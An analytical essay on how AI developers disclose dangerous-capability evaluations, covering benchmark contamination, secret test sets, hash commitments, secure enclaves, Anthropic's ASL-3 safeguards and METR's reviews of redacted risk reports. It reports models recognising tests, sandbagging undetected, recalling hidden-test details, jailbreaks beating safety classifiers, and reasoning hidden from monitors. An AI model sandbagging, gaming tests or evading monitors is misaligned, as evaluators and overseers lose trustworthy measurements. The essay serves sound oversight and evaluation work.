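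Outside evaluators have shown that fuller reporting is possible. SecureBio has published results for a model that was not yet released, including the names of the tests, the answer formats and how the model compared with others. It also disclosed that two other models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests. Refusal rates help readers interpret low scores, which can mean that a model refused to answer rather than that it didn't know. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, so it is unlikely to have overlooked an obvious hazard in publishing these figures.

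### Cost, trade secrets and combined details

Developers can reply that thorough reporting takes time, and that they write these reports under commercial deadlines. Under STREAM, a report on ten multiple-choice tests with human comparisons would have to address about 155 items, 15 for each test and five for the report as a whole. However, STREAM found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria, and it includes a three-page template. Details that several tests share need to appear only once.

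Cost is a better reason for not running a study than for not reporting one. Hiring experts to take a test is expensive, and STREAM lets a developer explain why it didn't do so and offer another comparison. But copying an expert score from a published paper, or stating how many questions a test has, costs almost nothing. Reed and colleagues also allow that the people writing the reports may not have thought to include some of the missing items, in which case a checklist would fix the problem.

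Trade secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding elicitation methods and private questions that a company paid to develop. The Forum accepts the commercial argument for bespoke tests, which it would keep private or share only with trusted experts. It restricts elicitation details only because they could help people misuse a model. Reed and colleagues suggest that a developer with valuable elicitation methods publish what it can and show the rest to an independent party, which would publicly confirm that the work followed best practice. A member company could argue that the public tier lists what is safe to publish, and that the company never agreed to give up commercially useful information. That is a fair reading of the tiers, but the company would then have to stop citing hazard as its reason and explain what a rival could gain from a sample question with the sensitive parts removed.

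The hardest objection to answer is that details which are harmless separately may be dangerous together. Governments use a similar argument, known as the mosaic theory, when they refuse freedom-of-information requests for innocent-looking documents. Suppose an attacker is choosing among 1,000 combinations of biological agent and method. A clue that rules out nine in ten of them still leaves 100, which may seem acceptable, but three independent clues of that kind leave only one. A report might supply all three by naming the area in which the model did best, printing a redacted sample task, and describing the step at which novices usually fail. OpenAI took this kind of risk seriously in its GPT-4 trial, giving each participant a different agent for each task.

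This argument justifies more caution than checking each item separately would suggest, but it doesn't apply to every item. The number of questions, the experts' average, the margin of error and the threshold describe the measurement, so even publishing all of them would not rule out any of the attacker's 1,000 combinations. The argument does apply to the domain, the sample tasks, the threat model and some elicitation methods.

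Even there, a developer rarely needs to withhold everything. Removing one of the three clues leaves the attacker with ten combinations, and removing two leaves 100, so the developer can start with the clue readers need least. In the invented test, it might say "biology" instead of "virology" and keep the sample question, which tells readers much more about what the score means.

Neither proposal has a rule for combinations. The Forum's demand for high confidence would lead a cautious developer to withhold more, while STREAM would let it send an item it is unsure about to an independent body. STREAM's approach is better because the developer has to name the combination it is worried about, and someone else can judge whether the worry is reasonable. It also helps when the clues come from different companies' reports, a problem no company can solve alone. A government institute that reads several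 developers' unpublished details before release is more likely to notice the combination.

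## Keeping test questions secret so that scores mean something

Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test, which is a reason to keep them secret even in subjects that pose no danger. Much of the best evidence of this problem comes from maths and programming, where test-makers can publish what went wrong without helping an attacker.

### How publication spoils a test

The best-known problem is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, and it can happen unintentionally. OpenAI checked a popular programming test for contamination and found signs of it in models from three developers, including OpenAI itself.

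A developer can also tune a model towards a test without training it on the answers. The developer might train it on practice questions in the same style, or try many versions of the model and report the best result. Suppose ten versions each have a 50% chance of solving any question in a test of 200. Luck typically moves each score by about 3.5 points, so the best of the ten will score about 55% on average. Secrecy makes it harder to find similar practice questions, but it doesn't stop a developer from reporting only the best version's score.

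A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Their results imply that, given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people about 92%. Newer models may well do better. Keeping questions secret prevents a model from recalling them, but it can still recognise a test if a question is unusually tidy or the answer would be easy to mark.

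In a dangerous-capability test, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake, but it also gives the developer an excuse to dismiss a high score as memorisation. Tuning is more worrying, because a developer that wanted a low score could train the model to refuse or fail the test questions while still helping with similar ones. A model that recognised the test might also hide its ability, and OpenAI has found that when researchers tell Astra to underperform, it can do so without being caught. Keeping the questions off the web does little to prevent tuning if the developer has them.

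### SWE-bench Verified: public questions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems, each based on a bug that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a report of the bug and the code from before the fix. It solves the problem if its own fix passes automated tests that it can't see. The problems and the original fixes are public.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an older set to remove the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review 18 months later, which covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a further team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of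 the 138 problems (59.4%).

Most of these faults caused the checks to reject correct answers. In one case, the checks relied on a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the checks tested for fixes to three problems when the description mentioned only one.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole test. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the test's 500. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The audit would also have missed most checks that accept wrong answers, because those would mostly belong to problems that o3 solved, which the engineers did not examine.

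OpenAI first noticed contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." It had both remembered the software's later history and recognised the test. On a test of 500 problems, 31 account for about six points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. The model may have solved some of the 31 for other reasons, but contamination in even half of them would make a small lead over a rival meaningless.

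OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked the worst cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given too much away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and in one case Gemini needed only the problem's reference number. OpenAI did not report how many problems each model had seen, so readers can't use the results to correct any model's score.

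OpenAI helped create this test and competes on it, so readers have reason to be careful with its audit. But anyone can check the audit's examples, for example by looking up the "get_annotation" problem and seeing that the name is missing from the description.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where contamination was rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test too.

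### FrontierMath: mostly private questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that the research organisation Epoch AI has mostly kept private. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) described hundreds of new problems developed with more than 60 mathematicians. A program can check each answer, and a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing it. At launch, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems.

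Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before the launch. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about 1 in 20. Later versions of the test turned out to have far more. According to a notice of 11 May 2026 in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed that most of the flags were right. It planned a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

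The corrected version came out on 12 June. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the 350 in the whole original set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the old main set to 28 February 2025 and the old set of hardest problems to 1 July 2025, so the errors had lasted more than 15 months in the main set and more than 11 in the hardest set.

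Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Correcting them raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same, so the faulty version was still useful for comparing models at maths. Similar errors in a dangerous-capability test would be much worse, because they would make every model look less dangerous than it is.

Errors in a marking guide could change a decision. In the invented biology test, the model got 116 of 200 questions right, or 58%. If the marking guide has wrong answers for 20 questions and the model got no credit for them, it scored 64% on the other 180. A developer with a 60% threshold would then wrongly conclude that the model was below it. Comparing the model's score with the virologists' is more reliable, because the same errors would lower their score too.

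It is not clear why Epoch's early estimate was so far off. The problems Epoch added later may have contained more errors, or the second reviewers may have missed many. These problems take specialists hours or days to solve, so a reviewer could easily overlook a small mistake.

The two cases also don't show that secrecy leads to more errors. Maths problems at this level are harder to check than software fixes, and OpenAI examined only about a quarter of SWE-bench Verified. That test was public, yet its errors were not corrected quickly either. In both cases, the organisation behind the test checked it and had access to models good enough to make the errors stand out. Secrecy matters more after errors are corrected, because the public cannot confirm that Epoch's 135 corrections were right.

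### Secret from whom?

The questions in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, were private, but OpenAI could see most of them. It had paid for the first 300 and owned them. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not at first say that OpenAI had access to the data. In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch accepted that its mathematicians had deserved to know. It also disclosed a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the material, which nobody outside the two organisations can check.

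Epoch AI withheld some problems and answers from OpenAI so that it could test whether access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set, but answers to only 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 hardest problems, with their answers. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the same kind of comparison for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro.

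| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI had the answers | Score where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, main set | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, hardest problems | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, hardest problems | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch AI found neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences statistically significant. The ten-point gap on the main set would fit with OpenAI having tuned its model towards the answers it had, but the smaller group has only 53 problems, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 25 points in that direction to 5 points in the other. Among the hardest problems, both models did better on those OpenAI had no access to, perhaps because they happened to be easier.

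There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but the comparison is too weak to rule it out. The comparison would need about 400 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of ten points. OpenAI could also see every question in the main set, so it could have worked out the missing answers itself.

Published work can also contain much of the answer to a secret question. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the hardest problems, one that no model had solved before, apparently because it found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the paper.

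Epoch AI has since tried an approach that needs no secret answers. It collected 68 unsolved maths problems and requires models to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found. Someone can still misstate a problem, and Epoch, which used AI to translate 18 of the problems into Lean, warns that there may be errors. This approach won't work for most biology tests, because no program can confirm that a suggested fix to a laboratory procedure would work, and a correct answer to an unsolved problem about weapons would itself be dangerous.

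### A virology test with restricted questions

There are two reasons to keep the questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test secret: they could help an attacker, and publishing them could make the scores unreliable. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting et al., 2025) describes 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only about 22% on questions matched to their own specialisms. The paper reports the test's size, format and expert scores, but the full set of questions is not public.

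This is a sensible division, and it gives readers most of what they need to interpret a score. They still can't check the answer key, which matters more than usual when experts score so low. The scores are low partly because experts must find every correct answer, and SecureBio also had specialists review the questions. But mathematicians had reviewed FrontierMath too, so a new check of the key by people who did not write it would be worth paying for.

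The restriction doesn't keep the questions from the developers either. OpenAI itself ran a version of the test on o3, so it had the questions. A test-maker can instead send its questions to the model over the internet and keep the answer key. But the questions then pass through the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. A written promise not to record them is worth having, and the test-maker can replace some of the questions each year in case the developer breaks it.

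### Sealing the test in advance

A secret test can also change without outsiders noticing. A developer might drop awkward questions, reduce the number of attempts, or move the threshold after seeing the score. Even if the developer announces a change, as Google DeepMind did with its weapons alert, outsiders can't judge it unless they have seen the old version. They had seen the old version of Anthropic's autonomy tasks.

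A cryptographic technique called a hash commitment would let a developer prove that it had not changed the test, without publishing the questions. For the invented biology test, it would work like this:

1. The developer puts the 200 questions, the marking guide, the scoring rule (any of ten attempts) and the threshold (the virologists' average) in one file. It also adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. There is no known practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make a second file that produces the same string.
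3. It publishes the string, with the date, before it tests the model.
4. It runs the test and publishes the score.
5. It gives the file to an auditor, who runs it through the same function. If the result matches the published string, the file has not changed. The auditor can then check the model's answers against the guide and confirm that the developer applied its own rule.

The random number prevents readers from guessing the threshold. If the file contained only the threshold, a reader could compute the string for every percentage from 1 to 100 and see which one matched.

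All this takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer, so it mainly requires the auditor's time. For the threshold and scoring rule, it is better still if the developer publishes them in advance, so that readers don't have to wait for an auditor to learn them.

The auditor doesn't have to see every question. The developer can seal each of the 200 questions separately, with its own random number, and publish the 200 resulting strings. A lottery that the developer does not control then picks 20 questions for the auditor to open. The auditor never sees the other 180, which is useful if the questions are dangerous. But a sample can miss faulty questions. If 20 of the 200 are faulty, a random sample of 20 will miss all of them about 11% of the time, and a sample of 40 about 1% of the time.

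These figures assume that the auditor recognises every faulty question in the sample. If the auditor spots each fault only half the time, the chance of finding none in a sample of 20 rises to about 35%. Epoch's experience suggests that missed faults are a serious problem. If 42% of the questions are faulty, a random sample of 20 is almost certain to contain several, so a low error count is probably due more to reviewers missing faults than to a lucky sample.

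An honest test-maker sometimes has to change a sealed test to correct known errors. It can publish a new string alongside the old one and note how many questions it changed and why. Epoch already does part of this by recording the date and the number of corrections and removals in its change log, and by keeping a page for the old version.

Sealing a test only ensures that an expert who reviews it sees the test the developer sealed. The expert still has to judge whether the questions and the elicitation are any good. A developer could seal 200 questions about textbook facts and pass an audit. It could also seal a plan for weak elicitation, with one attempt per question and no search tool, and the auditor would confirm only that the developer had followed the plan.

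A dishonest developer could still train the model on the questions before sealing them, or seal ten versions of the test and show the auditor only the most flattering one. A public, numbered list of every sealed test would make the second trick easy to spot. The developer could also run the sealed test on a weaker model than the one it released, and a fingerprint of the questions would not reveal this.

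### Secure enclaves and attestation

Special hardware can help show which model took the test. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that is designed to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can also produce an attestation, a signed record of exactly which software it is running. The test-maker sends the enclave its encrypted questions, the developer sends its encrypted model, and both receive only the result they agreed to release. The developer never sees the questions, which would guard against tuning the model to them much better than a promise would. If the attestation includes a fingerprint of the model, the developer can't secretly substitute another model.

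OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a small pilot of this procedure with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions in place of a secret model and secret questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. These projects suggest that the procedure works, but neither required a developer to trust it with a valuable model.

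The extra computing cost seems modest. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) found that protected mode slowed language models by less than 7% for most typical requests. That would add at most about $3,500 to a $50,000 round of tests, which is what Anthropic's 2023 autonomy tests could have cost to run. Setting up the system and getting both sides to approve the software would probably cost much more. Tests in which a model uses many tools or browses the web would also be harder to fit into an enclave than a list of questions.

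The hardware is not fully secure either. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. An attacker can use those keys to forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most outsiders lack but a developer running the test in its own data centre has. Using a neutral host would reduce this risk, but the developer would then have to send its model to that host.

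Enclaves can also make faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI discovered the errors in SWE-bench Verified by examining problems that o3 kept failing. If an enclave releases only the final score, nobody can see which questions the model failed or whether any answers marked wrong were right. The two sides would have to agree in advance to let a reviewer read at least some of the failed answers.

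## Safeguard details: Anthropic's report of May 2025

A test showing that a model needs stronger safeguards doesn't show whether those safeguards work. Outsiders have to judge that separately, and developers have a stronger reason to withhold the details because publishing them could expose the model's defences.

Anthropic first fully faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed stronger protection against misuse for weapons, but it could not rule this out, so as a precaution it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. By then, the company used the levels to describe sets of safeguards, not models.

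Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the misuse protections met the company's standard. Anthropic labelled the second document a redacted version and said it had cut company secrets, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining.

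The third reason is the weakest. If an unfinished analysis influenced the decision to release the model, it is part of the evidence, and the company can publish it with a warning. Anthropic did this with one small trial, which it labelled preliminary.

### Protections against misuse

The main protection is a set of classifiers, language models that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic explained that it describes prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that may be acceptable but are relevant to the threat, then generates artificial examples of all three and trains the classifiers on them. It also disclosed that it monitors conversations afterwards, exempts some vetted users, pays up to $26,000 for reports of serious weaknesses, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets.

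Most of the testing concerned universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections, and a universal one works on most questions in a dangerous area. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

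Anthropic reported that the successful jailbroken answers were usually less detailed than those of an unguarded model, whose scores it called "consistently much higher". It also published the scores in a table, so readers can check this description. The unguarded model scored higher on seven of the eight questions and lower on one, and the jailbroken answers earned about 69% of its total score. Anthropic noted that participants moved on once they had a passing score, so the gap partly reflects when they stopped.

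But these results are for classifiers that Anthropic did not release. Anthropic warned that the production versions might be less robust because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests. They also covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic reported the results of automated tests for the version it was about to release.

| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
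| SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Material from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 prompts that apply known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks that outside testers had found on an early version | 98.3% |

Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the two question sets with the lowest figures, because both leave out the most dangerous material. The 100% is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not give the number of prompts. In the fourth test, about 30 prompts got through. If they all involved the same question, the classifiers may have had a serious blind spot, whereas failures spread across all 25 questions would be less worrying. Anthropic could have reported how the failures were distributed without naming any question.

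The preliminary trial tested whether a jailbreak was useful to a novice. Twenty-four people with scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology wrote plans for obtaining a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model and an expert's jailbreak. The unguarded group did significantly better than both other groups, which is good evidence that this jailbreak made the model less useful.

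Anthropic found no significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group, but this is weaker evidence because each group had only eight people. With groups that small, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real gain only if it was at least about 1.5 standard deviations. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would help an attacker as little.

### Protections for the weights

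Anthropic's account of weight security lists many measures but hardly any test results. The company had added more than 100 controls. It required a second person to approve access to the weights, blocked unapproved software on staff computers, tightened the review of changes to important code, and set what it called preliminary limits on how much data could leave its secure systems.

Anthropic described most of the other controls only briefly in the report, explaining that space was limited and that security professionals already know them. Those are reasonable grounds for a summary, but they are not security reasons for withholding details.

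One of the report's few figures is the share of employees who work on security. The policy expected 5–10%, and Anthropic reported 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent" roles, so readers can see that the company only just met the expectation. The audits are harder to judge. Outside auditors had examined an early design and made what Anthropic called important suggestions, but the company did not disclose them or say which it had adopted. Anthropic should keep unfixed weaknesses private, but it could publish the auditors' overall verdict.

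Anthropic had also narrowed the standard days before the release. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May, excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Readers could see this change because the standard and a log of its revisions were public. If Anthropic had published only a statement that it met the standard, outsiders would not have known that the standard had become easier to meet.

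### Could a reader tell that the standard was met?

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for the ASL-3 safeguards. For misuse, it planned four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. All four appear in the 2025 documents.

Anthropic had earlier listed 17 kinds of security control in general terms, to avoid exposing its defences. Its 2025 report repeats most of them but does not mention the planned Executive Risk Council or the sweeps of offices for surveillance devices. Anthropic says that the 2025 list is incomplete, so a reader cannot tell whether it dropped these plans or just left them out, though confirming that the council existed would have been of little use to a thief.

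The plans let readers check which protections Anthropic had built but set no target for how well the protections should work. The policy required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model and listed seven criteria.

| Criterion | What the public could see | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | An outline and some of the experts consulted | The detailed threat models |
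| Defence in depth | The layers and how they fit together | How well most layers work separately |
| Red-teaming | Results for earlier classifiers, and automated tests of a near-final version | The number of people who attacked the near-final version, and their hours |
| Rapid remediation | An experiment in retraining the classifiers | How long it takes to notice a real jailbreak |
| Monitoring | What Anthropic would watch for | Most of the levels that would call for action |
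| Trusted users | The general grounds for an exemption | How many users had one |
| Partners' systems | A short summary | The full documentation |

Anthropic had a strong reason to withhold its detailed threat models. Publishing them could draw attention to ways of misusing the model and make attempts more likely, which is known as an attention hazard. It still published an outline, in which people with basic technical training need the model's help repeatedly over a long period.

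The reason is less convincing for the systems on which partner companies run Anthropic's models. The safeguards report withholds details of these systems as confidential, but the companion document summarises them in a few lines, so some of the material was evidently safe to publish.

Even a reader who had every missing detail would lack a definition of "robust", because the policy does not give one. Anthropic also deliberately set no pass mark for red-teaming. In the safeguards report, it interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged stricter readings, which would require it to guard against unlikely routes too or stop every attack, but rejected them as disproportionate.

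Anthropic deserves credit for setting out an interpretation that readers can dispute. But it did so in the report where it declared success, not in the policy, so outsiders could not have used the interpretation beforehand to predict what would count as failure.

The clearest measure of success in the report is a forecast. Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which allows for up to 73 days a year. Readers might disagree about whether this counts as robust, even though such jailbreaks had previously been easy to find for most models. Anthropic does not promise in the report to publish the actual number of days.

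The public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic had made misuse considerably harder. Whether it had met the standard depends on the company's own interpretation of it.

### When disclosure helps defenders

Computer security has an old argument against keeping defences secret. In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A leaked key is much easier to replace than a whole system. Publishing the design also lets honest experts look for flaws.

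A classifier does not fit this principle neatly because it has nothing quite like a key. A wrong guess at a good cipher's key reveals almost nothing about the right key, but anyone who uses a guarded model can see some of what the classifier blocks. Secrecy therefore can't be the main defence, though it may still slow an attacker down.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) asked why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) summarise his answer in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Publishing software code tends to help defenders because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of a flaw can fix it. An army keeps the location of its mines secret because it has little to learn from outsiders about its minefield.

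One reader, Byrden (2004), objected in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security* that supporters of disclosure do not want to publish every last detail, which is a good reason to apply Swire's argument to each detail separately. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. Anthropic's note on its redactions lists both motives but does not specify which one applies to each redaction.

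Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lessons of software security carry over to AI research. A software company can often write a fix and send it to users within weeks, but many harms from AI have no such fix. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop relying on familiar voices. Biology has a similar problem, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

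They also warned that knowing how a defence works can help an attacker avoid it. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, built a detector for such articles. When they removed the articles it caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest, unless they retrained it on many of those remaining articles.

A developer can patch a safeguard classifier by updating it centrally, even though nobody can patch the harm from a biological weapon. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known attacks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The retraining also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in one advanced biology set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

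A weakness in a classifier is most dangerous before the developer fixes it, which supports delaying publication more than keeping details secret permanently. A failure in weight security is harder to fix, because the developer cannot update a stolen copy of the model.

### Design, triggers and failure rate

Developers have the least reason to keep a classifier's general design secret. An attacker will learn that a filter exists as soon as it blocks something, and knowing that the developer trained it on artificial examples does not reveal where it fails. If the developer publishes the design, other developers can copy what works and researchers can suggest improvements. Anthropic evidently agreed, since it had already published the research behind its classifiers.

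Secrecy is much easier to defend for the exact triggers. Publishing them would expose the filter, and a detailed list of forbidden topics would also be an attention hazard. That hazard can remain even after the developer replaces the triggers. Wider scrutiny would have some benefit for defenders, but they can get much of that benefit privately. Anthropic gives selected researchers test questions related to its threat models and pays them for the weaknesses they find. Scientists whose legitimate work is blocked need a general description of the forbidden topics and a way to apply for an exemption, not the triggers themselves.

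The overall failure rate is much closer in sensitivity to the safeguards' design than to their triggers, because knowing that 1.7% of a set of attacks got through does not reveal which ones. A developer could object that a high rate would attract attackers, or that comparing rates would lead them to the company with the weakest safeguards. This is a fair reason to fix the problem before publishing the figure, but not to withhold it permanently, because customers and governments also need to know which safeguards are weak. Failure rates for particular topics or methods are more sensitive, so a developer could show them to an outside reviewer instead of publishing them.

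A classifier's failure rate is not very informative without the share of harmless requests it blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would never let an attack through, but it would make the model unusable. Anthropic wrote that it had reduced wrongful blocking significantly since the research stage, but gave no rate for the version it released.

Readers can also learn little from the single-attempt rate about persistent attackers, who are the ones the standard mentions. If each attempt independently had a 1.7% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 58% chance of getting at least one answer. But Anthropic thinks an attacker would need good answers to dozens of questions, and the single-attempt rate doesn't measure how hard those would be to get. The 1.7% also comes from old attacks, so new ones might succeed more often.

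The time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure. Anthropic published this figure for the earlier chemical-weapons classifiers but not for the biology classifiers it released. For those, it disclosed only that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it had identified remedies. Publishing the number of testers, their total hours and the exact number of successes would not have revealed how any jailbreak worked.

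### Disclosures in 2026

Anthropic has since started to publish its plans for improving its safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, it maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed goals. Anthropic says it cut parts of the public version for reasons that include protecting intellectual property and not telling attackers too much about its "current protections".

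All full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete roadmap. Under the 2024 policy, most staff received only summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards. Material that every full-time employee can read is probably less dangerous than a detailed threat model, so showing it to a trusted outsider should add little risk.

One of the roadmap's goals was to write an internal report on how changes to Anthropic's data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic completed the report on 29 March 2026 and announced that it had met the goal. Readers can see from the announcement that the company did the work, but not whether the safeguards improved.

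The word "current" in Anthropic's explanation suggests that some of these details should not stay secret permanently. Once the company has replaced a protection, it has much less reason to withhold how often the old one failed. For the safeguards of May 2025, the most useful figure would be the number of days on which a highly effective universal jailbreak was publicly available, because readers could compare it with the forecast of one day in five to ten.

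## Redacted risk reports with an outside reader

Some details are too sensitive to publish but safe enough to show to a few people outside the company. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read the full text of some of its risk reports and publish an opinion on the argument and the redactions. One critic of Anthropic's unpublished policies suggested a similar audit in 2024.

The arrangement usually works like this:

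1. The developer writes a full report and marks the passages it wants to cut.
2. The reviewer reads the full text under a confidentiality agreement, asks questions, and sometimes interviews staff.
3. The reviewer sends the developer a draft opinion, and the developer may revise the report in response.
4. The developer checks the reviewer's text for confidential information.
5. The developer publishes the redacted report, and the reviewer publishes its opinion.

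METR looks at what kind of information the developer cut, whether the stated reasons are right, and whether the cuts balance the company's interests fairly against the public's. It also considers whether any cut is material to its disagreements with the report. This last check is the most useful to readers, because they learn from it whether a passage they can't see matters to someone who has seen it.

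### October 2025: small cuts and a corrected answer

In the first report to go through this process, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material METR received: the report with and without redactions, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 was below a higher threshold for autonomy.

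METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on the relevant abilities, and that it had shared everything its researchers would consider essential. A checklist lets a developer keep the details private while still committing to an answer. METR asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and it wanted to interview some who had not yet seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

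Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. METR asked for details, which someone with only the public version of the report could not have known to do. Anthropic then investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

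METR described the redactions as "relatively small" but did not count them. The redacted passages covered how Anthropic filters training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the cuts fit these reasons, but it mentioned only competitors as benefiting from disclosure. It also confirmed that the public version marked each cut where it occurred, which gives readers some assurance that Anthropic had not altered the rest.

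Only two of the withheld items were material to METR's assessment: an estimate of the increase in effective compute used for Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both, but recommended that the public version summarise them. Anthropic then added that it had shared this information with METR. However, METR could not directly verify the compute estimates, so both it and readers had to rely on Anthropic for them.

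METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft. Its main worry was that Opus 4 could act on bad aims almost reflexively, without writing out any reasoning that Anthropic's tests would detect.

### March 2026: five redacted passages

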